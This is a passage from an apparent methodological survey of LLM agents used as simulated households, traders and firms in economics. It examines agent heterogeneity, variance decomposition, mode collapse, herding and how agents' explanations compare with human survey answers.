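The skill score is not evidence about an agent's explanations, because D compares only distributions of decisions. A researcher could delete every explanation from the transcripts, or swap them at random between agents, and the score would stay the same. Manning and Horton's number-picking agents matched the students perfectly, but each agent chose its number because it was instructed to. If asked why it requested 17, such an agent could easily have given a false explanation that sounded much like a student's, such as that it expected its opponent to request 18.

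The level-based agents are a harder case. Their written reasoning may have produced their decisions, since they wrote their thoughts before choosing, adapted when the payoffs changed, and were prompted to reason the way their explanations describe. But the instruction to be a "1, 2, and 3-level thinker" could also have shifted the model towards 17 and 18 directly, without the choice depending on the written reasoning. Both possibilities give the same choices in all 1,490 games, so they also give the same score against every baseline.

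## Differences in behaviour when every agent sees the same signal

When interest rates rise, Dana cuts her spending because her mortgage costs more. Her retired neighbour has no debt and earns more on his savings, so he may spend a little more. Another neighbour never hears the news. People also disagree about what such news means. In experiments by the economist Peter Andre and colleagues, people who read about the same hypothetical shock thought of different mechanisms and predicted different effects.

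A simulation can get the average household right and still give the wrong result, because some outcomes depend on how widely households differ. Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) is the classic demonstration, and it can be applied to a bank run. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, each of whom withdraws once enough others have. One needs nobody to go before her, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. Each withdrawal triggers another until all 100 have withdrawn. If the depositor who was waiting for one other person waits for two instead, the run stops after a single withdrawal, although the average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51. With 100 copies of the average depositor, nobody would withdraw in either case.

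Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that how much agents' behaviour needs to vary depends on the question being studied. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when every household follows the same rule, and a question about whether a market has an equilibrium may not need much variety either. Questions about tipping points or distributions do need a lot of variety. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent LLM simulations and judged that nine addressed such questions. Only four of the nine had checked both the average and the variance of behaviour against outside evidence, and EconAgent was not one of the four. Most of the studies in the full review that checked variance found less of it than among people.

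Optimists such as Jacy Anthis and colleagues accept that LLM agents lack diversity but expect that researchers can manage the problem. When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues advise researchers to claim only qualitative, group-level patterns. This advice works for Schelling's model but not for the bank-run example, where the spread of thresholds determines whether a run happens at all. Researchers can tell which kind of case they have by adjusting the agents' variety by hand and checking whether the result changes.

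### Lasting differences and noise

Agents can give different answers to the same signal because they differ from one another, or because each of them answers erratically. A standard identity separates the two:

Var(a|s) = Var_i(E[a|i,s]) + E_i(Var[a|i,s])

Here a is the decision, s the signal and i the agent. The between-agent term, Var_i(E[a|i,s]), is the variance of the agents' average decisions, and only this term measures heterogeneity. The within-agent term, E_i(Var[a|i,s]), is the average variance of each agent's decisions around its own mean.

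Suppose a researcher tells 100 agents that the interest rate has risen from 3% to 5% and asks each one by what percentage it will cut its spending. Each agent answers 20 times, starting with a blank memory each time. Suppose she can also do this with 100 households that don't remember being asked before. Half the households have mortgages and cut their spending by 8% on average, while the other half have savings and cut it by 2% on average. Each household's answers have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

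| Population | Between-agent variance | Within-agent variance | Total | Between-agent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| LLM agents, low temperature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| The same LLM agents, high temperature | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 5% |

Raising the temperature gives the LLM agents the same total variance as the households, but a different set of agents would make the big cuts each time they were asked. A researcher who looked only at the total variance would wrongly think that she had solved the problem. If the government then offered to pay the extra interest on mortgages, the households with mortgages would stop cutting and the average cut would fall from 5% to 1%. The LLM agents would all respond to the offer in almost the same way, whatever their response was, because they hardly differ in anything the policy could act on.

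An average of 20 noisy answers is still slightly noisy, so the variance of the 100 observed averages overstates the between-agent term by a twentieth of the within-agent term. For the high-temperature agents, that variance would be 0.5 + 9.5/20, or about 0.98, nearly twice the true value. A researcher can subtract this excess only if she has asked each agent more than once. Few researchers do this, at least in finance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of record that a reviewer of an LLM trading agent would want, and reruns of a decision on identical inputs are the kind that studies least often keep.

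Human data from a single survey wave have the same problem. Each person answers once, so the spread mixes lasting differences with misreadings, moods and rounding. Asking the same people again before their circumstances change would separate the two, because the correlation between their first and second answers estimates the between-agent share. In the invented example, it would be 0.9 for the households and 0.05 for the high-temperature agents. Without a repeat survey, a researcher who tunes her agents to match a survey's total spread doesn't know how much of that spread should come from differences between agents.

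### Agents compared with the Survey of Consumer Expectations

*Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of LLM agents with real households facing the same economic news. It uses 24 waves, from 2016 to 2023, of a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of about 1,100 American household heads per wave. In one question, respondents gave probabilities for ten possible changes in their household's spending over the next year, from a fall of 12% or more to a rise of 12% or more. In another, they gave the chance that they would accept a job paying less than 80% of the average salary they expected to be offered. Each question had more than 26,000 responses.

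The prompts gave the agents the respondents' characteristics, such as age, education, housing and income. They also included four months of figures for inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate, along with the conditions and the answer from the previous wave. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which now have successors.

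For the overall score, they averaged the answers in each wave and calculated a Spearman correlation across the waves. It equals 1 if people and agents put the waves in the same order, from the lowest expected spending growth to the highest. They also correlated the answers of each demographic group with those of its own agents and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight. These are the results for spending:

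| Model | Overall | By age | By education | By housing | By income | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.19 | −0.10 | −0.23 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.17 | −0.27 | 1.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.88 |

On the job question GPT-5 scored 0.68 overall and between −0.02 and 0.15 within groups.

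The KL divergences reflect what researchers call mode collapse, in which the models' answers bunch around one typical value while people's are widely spread. Wu and colleagues give another example from a game in which players guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. Both teams attribute this to training that rewards probable answers. Later training on human ratings, which Liu and colleagues also mention, seems a likelier cause than learning to predict text, because it favours safe answers. A model predicts text best by giving every answer the probability it has in the data.

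Some of the bunching in the survey comparison is an artefact of averaging. Each model answer is an average of five, which removes some of the noise that remains in each human answer. In the invented case, averaging five answers would cut the total variance of the high-temperature agents from 10 to 0.5 + 9.5/5, or 2.4. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also averaged the answers of some modified agents (described below) and got a distribution close to the human one.

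A high overall correlation with low correlations inside the groups suggests that a model reproduces changes in the national average but not how each group responds. Suppose there are equal numbers of homeowners and renters. Inflation makes everybody expect to spend 2% more, while a rate rise takes three points off the homeowners' figure and adds three to the renters'. Homeowners then expect to spend 1% less and renters 5% more, an average of 2% more. A model that answers 2% for everybody gets the average exactly right but is three points off for each group.

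The published subgroup figures are hard to accept, though. About two-thirds of American households own their homes, so the homeowners' average should follow nearly the same path as the national one. GPT-5's correlation could hardly be 0.84 for the country and around −0.10 for owners and renters. Small samples might distort the correlations for eleven income brackets with roughly 100 people in each, but not for several hundred homeowners. Perhaps the calculation removed the movement that all groups share to test the differences between them, but Liu and colleagues don't describe this step. They also report two different values for the modified agents' correlation by age (0.26 and 0.34) and by housing (0.24 and 0.28). These figures need recomputing before anyone relies on them.

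### The test with and without dates

GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so Liu and colleagues could check for data leakage by adding the survey date to the prompt. If the date helps only for the years the model has read about, the model is probably recalling those years. These are the correlations for spending:

| Model and prompt | All waves | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
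|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with date | 0.71 | 0.36 | −0.39 |
| GPT-3.5, without date | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5, with date | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5, without date | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Including the date in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 for periods before its training cutoff and made little difference for later ones. The contrast was sharper on the job question, where the date raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.15 to 0.71 before the cutoff and lowered it from 0.29 to 0.25 after it. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the date, but Liu and colleagues rightly don't take this as proof that it was reasoning. GPT-5's training data run past the end of the survey, and an unemployment rate of 14.8% in the prompt identifies April 2020 about as well as a date would.

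The results for GPT-3.5 also show that an overall correlation can mean little. Without dates, the model's answers had no correlation with people's before the cutoff and a negative one afterwards, yet the correlation over the whole period was 0.36. That figure must come mostly from a difference in level between the two periods, probably caused by the inflation of 2021 to 2023. An agent that only raised its answer when inflation was high could score as well. The later period also has only seven waves, so GPT-5's 0.96 means that one pair of neighbouring waves is in the wrong order, and GPT-3.5's negative scores could easily be chance.

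### A causal graph that tells agents how to differ

Liu and colleagues tried to restore the missing variety with a graph of economic causes. An LLM proposes links through which inflation, unemployment or interest rates might affect spending, and it gives each link a direction and a strength s between 0 and 1. The program then searches Google Scholar and drops the links that the abstracts don't support. For each remaining link, the LLM picks the two personal characteristics that matter most and scores every category of person with a δ between −1 and 1. The link's weight for a particular person is

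w = s × (1 + δ₁) × (1 + δ₂)

If s is 0.6, a household with scores of 0.5 and −0.2 gets a weight of 0.72, and one with scores of −0.5 and −0.2 gets 0.24. The program multiplies the weights along each path by the size of the shock and writes the strongest path into the agent's prompt. For one agent, a 32-year-old man in Nevada, it wrote that rising inflation can increase his household's spending through "Wage growth expectation", with a strength of 0.8220, and that his full-time job and income strengthen the effect.

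With these additions, GPT-3.5's overall correlation for spending rose from 0.36 to 0.86, its correlation by income rose from −0.21 to 0.39, and the KL divergence fell from 0.75 to 0.03. When Liu and colleagues removed the personal scores, the correlation by income dropped to 0.16.

The agents differ because their prompts, which draw on the graph, specify which way each should move and how strongly people like them react. The scores came from an LLM and not from the survey, so the comparison isn't circular, and a bad graph would presumably have matched the survey badly. But the improvement is evidence for the graph more than for the agents. Liu and colleagues even found that the summed strengths of the chosen paths closely followed the human trend without any agent's answer. The obvious baseline is therefore a formula that turns the graph directly into a spending forecast, and they didn't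 test one. The graph could also have reintroduced leakage, because the more advanced LLMs that built it may have been trained on text about the survey years, even though GPT-3.5 was not.

Two further tests add little evidence. Liu and colleagues put the modified agents into EconAgent, fed it real data from April 2020 to December 2021, and found a correlation of 0.39 between simulated and actual unemployment, against −0.36 for the original agents. That is an improvement, but 0.39 is still weak over 21 months. They also asked two doctoral students in economics to choose the more rational of two explanations, one based on the graph and one written by GPT-5. The students preferred the graph-based explanation in 91% of cases for low-income households and 75.5% for high-income ones. The graph supplies economic mechanisms checked against the literature, so one would expect economists to find explanations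 based on it plausible.

### Markets in which agents see the same prices

Survey respondents don't affect one another, but traders do. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds. Everyone sees the same past prices, and the average forecast determines the next price in one of two ways:

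positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + noise

negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + noise

Both markets are in equilibrium at a price of 60. If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5 with positive feedback and 50.5 with negative feedback. Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where expecting a higher price creates demand. Negative feedback resembles farming, where expecting a higher price leads to a bigger harvest and so a lower price.

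GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, queried in spring 2024, reproduced the main difference between the human markets. Prices reached equilibrium quickly with negative feedback and approached it slowly with positive feedback. To reproduce this difference, the agents needed a high temperature and a memory of their own reasoning over at least three rounds.

To compare individual behaviour, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted a rule to each participant's forecasts:

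forecast = α₁ × last price + α₂ × own last forecast + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × last price change + noise

A participant with a β near 1 expects trends to continue, and one with an α₁ near 1 and a β near 0 repeats the last price. The coefficients describe how someone forecasts throughout the game, and the noise term captures the remaining variation. Comparing coefficients therefore comes close to measuring the between-agent variance alone. The LLM agents differed less from one another than people did.

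Because all six agents had the same instructions, any lasting differences between them must have begun by chance. An agent that happens to extrapolate a trend early on will read its own reasoning in the next round and may well continue the same way. Memory can therefore turn noise into a habit, which is an exception to the rule that temperature creates no heterogeneity. Researchers can easily test whether the habit counts as a trait by clearing the memories, restarting the simulation and checking whether the same agents become trend followers.

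When agents agree too much, a simulation may not produce the behaviour an economist wants to study. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning and colleagues ran asset markets with LLM traders that knew the expected dividends and interest rates. Prices stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, so these traders are poorly suited to studying the bubbles that people often produce.

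### Herding and acting alike

Traders sometimes ignore their own information and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLM agents do this too by repeating a 2009 experiment that had used 32 financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. All traders see the price and the past trades, and each gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. They say in advance what they would do for each colour.

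When everyone knows that there has been news, the price already reflects past trades, and traders do best to follow their private signal. When the market maker can't tell whether there has been any news, the price lags behind and following the crowd is sometimes more profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) give the share of decisions that followed the private signal on both colours:

| Traders | Known news | Uncertain news |
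|---|---|---|
| Financial professionals | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38.3% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 100% |
| Average of the four models | 61.0% | 97.4% |

None of the models herded, while the professionals herded in about 5% to 6% of decisions. Hansen and Lee conclude that trading on AI advice might produce fewer bubbles. However, their headline figure of 61% for known news averages models that ranged from 37% to 98%, so it is a poor guide to what any one model would do.

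The models avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored past trades. In one round with uncertain news, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. Given the past trades, the asset was actually worth 96 on white and 83 on blue, so buying was right in either case. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on making profitable decisions, the agents herded in 47% of decisions.

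Changing the colours also had a large effect. The agents followed their signal 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but 50.8% of the time when the colours were swapped. With the swapped colours, they traded the wrong way on both colours in a quarter of decisions. If every copy of a model associates red with bad news, the resulting mistakes won't cancel out across agents.

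Agents can act alike without copying each other. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) distinguishes intentional herding, in which traders infer information from others, from unintentional herding, in which public signals or common constraints lead them to similar decisions. Hansen and Lee tested only for copying. A thousand agents running the same model can read the same news and all sell without looking at each other's trades. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, warn that a single fault in such a system becomes a common shock.

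*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measured this kind of agreement in the minority game, which penalises it. Eleven players choose side A or B at the same time. Those on the less popular side gain a point and the others lose one. The players were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and all received the same prompt, which showed the last three winning sides.

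In mixed groups, the choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while those of Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated. A single Pro agent did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents around it, by 0.11 points a round, although the result was noisy. When six of the eleven agents were Pro, they did worse than the other five by 0.33 points. When all eleven were Pro, the stronger model, they lost 0.40 points per agent per round, more than the average of about 0.25 that players would lose by tossing coins.

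The Pro agents were not identical in every round. After a given history, a lone Pro agent picked its preferred side about 74% of the time. If all the copies share that preference, the expected correlation between two of them is (2 × 0.737 − 1)², or 0.22, almost exactly what Chong and colleagues found. On this account the between-agent variance is zero: every agent has the same preference, and the spread is all noise. The noise doesn't stop them from crowding together. When each choice is equally likely to be A or B overall, the variance of the group's total vote, relative to coin tosses, is

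1 + (N − 1)ρ

where N is the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two. For the eleven Pro agents, ρ was 0.16, which gives 2.6. In a simulation of 1,000 agents with a ρ of 0.24, the average decision would vary as much as the average of about four independent agents.

Real households also react to the same news together, so a simulation should aim for the human level of correlation rather than zero. Chong and colleagues cite one direct comparison with people, by Ballestero and colleagues, in two-player games that reward players for choosing differently. Copies of the same model chose the same option 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Chong and colleagues' own experiment was a pilot with one pair of models and between one and three runs per setting, so its exact numbers could easily change.

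### Personas, different models and private information

Most simulations rely on personas to vary agents' behaviour, and personas do change it, but not always in the direction the researcher intends. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two LLM stock-market simulators on the small model Qwen3-8B. They gave the investors five personas, from risk-loving to very cautious, and held the market and the investors' holdings fixed. Order sizes should have fallen with each more cautious persona, but they rose at least once in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type. In one simulator, value investors' orders rose from 0.26% of their wealth with the second most cautious persona to 2.10% with the most cautious.

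Cao and colleagues also reworded personas without changing their meaning. In 44% of comparisons, the decisions differed by more than the usual variation between repeated runs. Two agents whose personas describe the same attitude to risk in different words will therefore differ in every run, and the variance split will include this difference in the between-agent variance, as if it were heterogeneity. To exclude it, a researcher needs to test several paraphrases of each persona and should attribute to the persona only the differences that remain across them.

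Their solution uses the LLM to score the news but not to decide trades. The LLM reads the news once for each type of investor, and each investor adds random noise to the resulting scores. A formula with a separate risk parameter for each investor then turns the scores into an order. As with Liu and colleagues' graph, the researcher specifies how investors differ, but here anyone can read and change the rule. Because the formula determines each order, it shows an investor's real reason for trading without a written explanation.

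Using different models for different agents is another way to get lasting differences. In *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, Hao and Xie (2025) asked five models, 16 times each, how a middle-aged Chinese worker should divide her resources between her working years and retirement. The prompt stated her preferences as a formula, so there was a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 came within 5% of it in 91% of cases, GPT-4o in 56%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 12.5% and Llama 3.1 405B in 4%. Hao and Xie then assigned the models to education groups in a simulated population.

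Repeating the same prompt was good practice, and it usefully showed that Llama's answers were the most scattered even though its temperature was the lowest of the five models. The assignment of models to education groups is much weaker, as Hao and Xie partly admit. People with less schooling may save badly, but there is no reason to think they make the same mistakes as Llama. Differences in arithmetic also disappear as models improve, and the leading models of late 2026 should all solve this problem easily. Chong and colleagues cite work by Ross and colleagues in which different LLMs made more similar choices as they became more capable.

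Private information is the most natural of the three sources because it explains much of why real people differ. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, identical agents bought or sold depending on the colour they saw. A new private signal each round adds to the within-agent variance, while lasting information, such as a mortgage or the memory of a lost job, adds to the between-agent variance.

A private random number can help agents avoid crowding together only if they use it. Chong and colleagues gave one to each player. The correlation among Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but it hardly changed in groups with three, and the Pro agents' advantage did not return. Their choices matched the simplest rule, choosing A if the number is below one half, in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. When Flash-Lite agents played among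 themselves, they mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but following that rule would not have produced the pattern of choices they made.

### Counting reasons

Some researchers look for heterogeneity in the agents' explanations instead of their decisions. In *Can LLMs Simulate Economic Agents?*, Qi, Guo and Qi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini manage 30 manufacturing firms. In each of five rounds, every firm decided whether to buy an automatic inspection system as its price fell, and named the most important factor in its decision. They counted 97 distinct factors in 150 decisions and took this as a sign of varied reasoning that standard theory leaves out.

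The three most common factors were "production disruption during integration" (14 mentions), "risk of production disruption during integration" (10) and "disruption to existing workflows" (9). All three express the same worry, and together they account for 22% of the decisions. The prompt had supplied this worry by describing the agents as practical managers who worry about "disruption to existing workflows", the exact wording of the third factor.

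In runs with 20 firms, the number of factors rose from 39 at a temperature of 0 to 86 at a temperature of 1. Final adoption varied between 35% and 50% with no clear trend. That variation may be noise, because two 20-firm runs with the same set-up, persona and temperature ended at 50% and 35%.

Changing the persona had a far larger effect. Half of the firms with practical managers had adopted the system by the end. All of the firms with "perfectly rational" managers had adopted it by the fourth round, and none of those with cautious family owners ever did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the personas represent types of firm whose adoption rates bracket those in the real world, but any possible rate would fall between 0% and 100%. They also acknowledge that the personas effectively define the agents' behaviour.

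The cautious owners show most clearly why counting reasons is a poor measure. They made the same decision 100 times out of 100 but gave 62 different factors for it. A better measure would put the same decision to each firm 20 times, merge the paraphrased reasons, and apply the variance split to the result. If the main reason varies as much across one firm's attempts as it does across firms, the firms don't have different reasons.

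## Comparing agents' explanations with people's explanations

A simulated firm might give the same reason every time and still give one that no real manager would. To check, a researcher needs people's answers to the same question, in their own words, and a way to turn both sets of answers into data.

### Turning answers into data

Suppose a survey asks how a rise in interest rates would affect inflation. One person writes, "Loans will cost more, so people will buy less and prices will come down." Another writes, "Businesses will raise prices to cover their higher interest payments."

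The simplest method is to count words. The researcher lists word stems for each topic and reports the share of answers that contain at least one of them. The list for demand might include "buy" and "spend", and the list for labour "job", "hire" and "work". Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result, but it doesn't account for meaning. "That's how I worked it out" counts as a mention of labour. The second answer above is entirely about firms' costs but doesn't contain the word "cost".

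Human coders can do better. Two people independently assign each answer to categories from a written guide, such as "describes a mechanism", "admits to guessing" or "talks about politics". Their raw rate of agreement can mislead when a category is rare. If each coder marks 10% of answers as political, they will agree on 82% of answers even if they mark them at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

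κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agree on 91% of the answers in this example have a kappa of only 0.5.

Causal diagrams keep more of the argument. The coder writes each answer as a chain of arrows from the shock to the outcome. The first answer becomes "interest rate → borrowing → spending → inflation" and the second "interest rate → firms' costs → inflation", which makes five different links in total. Suppose a group of agents gives the first chain as well, plus "interest rate → borrowing → spending → jobs → inflation". The agents' answers also contain five different links, three of which appear in the human answers. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared links by the number of different links in the two sets together:

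J = |H ∩ A| / |H ∪ A| = 3/7 = 0.43

H is the set of links in the human answers, and A is the set in the agents' answers. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no links.

The measure counts a link once, whether one person mentions it or a thousand do. The arrows also don't show whether one thing raises or lowers another, so "people will buy less, and shops will cut their prices" and "people will buy less, and shops will raise prices to protect their profits" produce the same diagram, although they imply opposite forecasts.

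### The same four shocks for households and experts

Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022) collected the best human data for this purpose in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*. They asked 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts how four economic shocks would affect inflation and unemployment. Everyone received the same information about the size of the shock and the recent state of the economy, so differences in that information can't explain why their forecasts differed.

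Each respondent first makes both forecasts for a baseline scenario in which nothing unusual happens, and then for a scenario with a shock. The perceived effect is the difference:

effect = forecast with the shock − forecast without it

Someone who expects 2% inflation if the oil price stays constant and 3% if it jumps has a perceived effect of one percentage point. For shocks in the opposite direction, such as a fall in the oil price, Andre and colleagues reverse the sign so that they can pool the answers. These are the upward shocks, in the wording that a later study gave to LLM agents:

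| Shock | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Oil price | A barrel costs $84 on average over the next year instead of $54, because of a production problem in the Middle East |
| Government spending | Spending grows by 2.4 percentage points more than usual, because of a new defence programme |
| Interest rate | The Federal Reserve unexpectedly raises its rate from 2.5% to 3% |
| Income tax | Rates rise by one percentage point, which costs a typical household about $400 |

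The survey also asks respondents for the main considerations behind their forecasts. Coders sorted these answers into nine types, including mechanisms, economic models, guesses, politics, historical comparisons and restatements of the forecast.

Andre and colleagues found wide disagreement, even about whether a given shock would push inflation or unemployment up or down. Some of this disagreement seems to arise because people think of different channels. Experts wrote mostly about firms' costs after an oil shock and mostly about demand after the other three. Many households brought up costs and jobs whatever the shock, and they were more likely than experts to guess or to talk about politics. A realistic set of agents should reproduce both the differences between the groups and the disagreement within each.

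### A simulated version of the survey

In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) put the four scenarios to 500 simulated households and 137 simulated experts. Their main results use Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which Alibaba released in July 2025. Three other models from that year also came close to the human data in most scenarios.

Each household agent plays a real respondent to the 2019 Michigan Survey of Consumers, a long-running American survey. Its prompt has four parts:

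- the respondent's age, sex, education, income, political affiliation and other characteristics
- the respondent's prior expectations, meaning whether he or she thought that prices and unemployment would rise, fall or stay the same
- two randomly chosen posts from the social network X, one about inflation and one about unemployment
- initial instructions, which describe the task and give the agent one of five levels of confidence

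Lin and colleagues instruct confident agents to rely on their prior expectations and unconfident ones to give more weight to other information. They also randomly vary the model's temperature between agents.

The expert agents have a professional biography instead of the personal characteristics, and documents from a tailored web search instead of the posts. Their prior expectations come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey is anonymous, so Lin and colleagues randomly paired its forecasts with biographies. They found 47 real biographies and had a language model write another 90 in the same style.

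The baseline is the same model with only the initial instructions.

Lin and colleagues compare forecasts by drawing one histogram for the people and another for the agents, then calculating the correlation between the bar heights. They also report cosine similarity, a related measure that doesn't subtract the average height first. Both are around 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5.

These measures are poor at detecting a lack of variety, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that five neighbouring bars contain 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people's forecasts, but 0%, 10%, 80%, 10% and 0% of the agents'. The variance of the agents' forecasts is then only a sixth of the human variance, yet the correlation is 0.96 and the cosine similarity 0.87. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' forecasts bunch together more than people's. A distance that accounts for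 how far apart the bars are, such as the Wasserstein distance, would show how much more.

For the explanations, they turned the answers into causal diagrams, pooled the links for each group and calculated the Jaccard overlap with the human links. Each cell gives the agents' overlap first and the baseline's second:

| Shock | Households, inflation | Households, unemployment | Experts, inflation | Experts, unemployment |
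|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.51 |
| Government spending | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.34 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Interest rate | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.70 / 0.48 | 0.92 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| Income tax | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.64 / 0.44 |

The agents score higher in all 16 comparisons, averaging 0.75 against 0.42. They also reproduce the main difference between the human groups. Simulated households guess and talk about politics more, while simulated experts refer more to mechanisms and models.

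In other respects the agents' explanations are less like people's. They contain more causal links in all 16 cases. For example, human experts explaining how oil prices affect unemployment used 3.7 links on average, while the expert agents used 6.1. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the explanations within each group differ in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. People scored between 0.53 and 0.60, the agents between 0.32 and 0.45, and the baseline between 0.14 and 0.28.

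The coding adds some uncertainty. Two smaller language models coded the agents' answers and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, and two graduate students checked the results. Both coding models derive from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the agents ran on its successor, so the consensus is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated coders. For the nine types of answer, the human figures came from Andre and colleagues' original coding, so some of the difference between people and agents could come from how their answers were coded.

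### What the baseline didn't know

In the baseline, the prompts for 500 households differ only in the level of confidence, which has five values. A model given five slightly different prompts will produce less varied answers than one given 500 descriptions of different people.

This lack of variety lowers the Jaccard overlap even if people also give every explanation the baseline gives. Suppose people mention ten different links, and the baseline keeps repeating the three most common ones. Its overlap is 0.3, about the lowest figure in the table, although people mention all three links too. Weighting each link by how often it occurs would show whether the baseline's explanations are strange or only repetitive. Lin and colleagues also don't report the overlap between two random halves of the human sample. That figure would be below 1, because rare links turn up in one half and not the other,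 and without it nobody can tell how close 0.75 is to the best possible score.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the comparison that models alone have "almost no capacity" to produce human-like distributions of expectations, and they credit the agents' architecture with adding it. But the baseline lacks both the architecture and the respondents' data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The household agents also have hardly any architecture. Their modules collect text about a respondent and paste it into a prompt, which the model answers once. The fairer baseline described earlier, a single prompt with all the agent's information, would be almost the same as the household agent. The comparison does measure the value of telling a model about real people, which on this evidence is large.

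The expert agents are a better test of architecture because their search step determines what each one reads. A researcher could isolate the search step's contribution by giving every expert a random selection of the same documents.

Data leakage is also harder to exclude than Lin and colleagues suggest. They argue that models don't normally train on individual survey records. But the 2022 article describes in prose what households and experts think about, and a model that had learned its gist could write suitably different answers for the two groups.

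### Would the priors alone do as well?

The prior expectations are closer than any other information in the prompts to what the agents have to predict, though how close depends on the experiment.

In the four scenarios, a rule that used only the priors would fail. The priors are only directions, such as "prices will go up", and they come from the Michigan survey rather than from Andre and colleagues' respondents. Even a rule that turned each direction into a number would give the same forecast with and without the shock, so the perceived effect would always be zero. The model therefore has to add something about how oil prices or taxes affect the economy.

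Lin and colleagues ran two further tests in which the priors are much more informative. One recreates an experiment by Felix Chopra and colleagues on house prices. Homeowners and renters saw an expert forecast that prices would grow by either 6% or 2% a year over the next decade, then gave their own expectations. The agents receive each respondent's earlier expectation as a percentage, along with the expert's forecast and the instruction to balance the two according to their confidence. One line of arithmetic does the same job:

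new expectation = (1 − w) × prior + w × expert's forecast

If w is 0.4, a renter who expected 3% growth raises that expectation to 4.2% after seeing the high forecast, or lowers it to 2.6% after the low one. Five values of w would represent the five levels of confidence.

The other test uses 3,000 respondents from the 2024 Michigan survey to predict the answers of a different 3,000 in 2025. Each agent's prompt includes one respondent's 2024 expectations for inflation or house prices, in percent, and the agent answers the same questions for 2025. The obvious baseline is to repeat the 2024 answers. Its score is the similarity between the 2024 and 2025 histograms, which can be calculated from the survey data without a language model. This baseline might do badly, because median expected inflation for the year ahead rose from about 3% in late 2024 to more than 6% in the spring of 2025, after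 new tariffs were announced. Anticipating part of that shift would count in the agents' favor, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show whether they did so.

Lin and colleagues didn't test either rule. Some evidence suggests that the agents and the formula would differ. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, estimated how LLM agents weigh priors and new signals, and found that an extra signal reduces the weight the agents put on each of the others, which doesn't happen in the simple formula. Other evidence suggests that the success comes from the human data. Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, built simulated forecasters that often beat the real ones at medium and long horizons. They attribute this to information that the models extract from past human forecasts.

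### When numbers and reasons depend on different parts of the prompt

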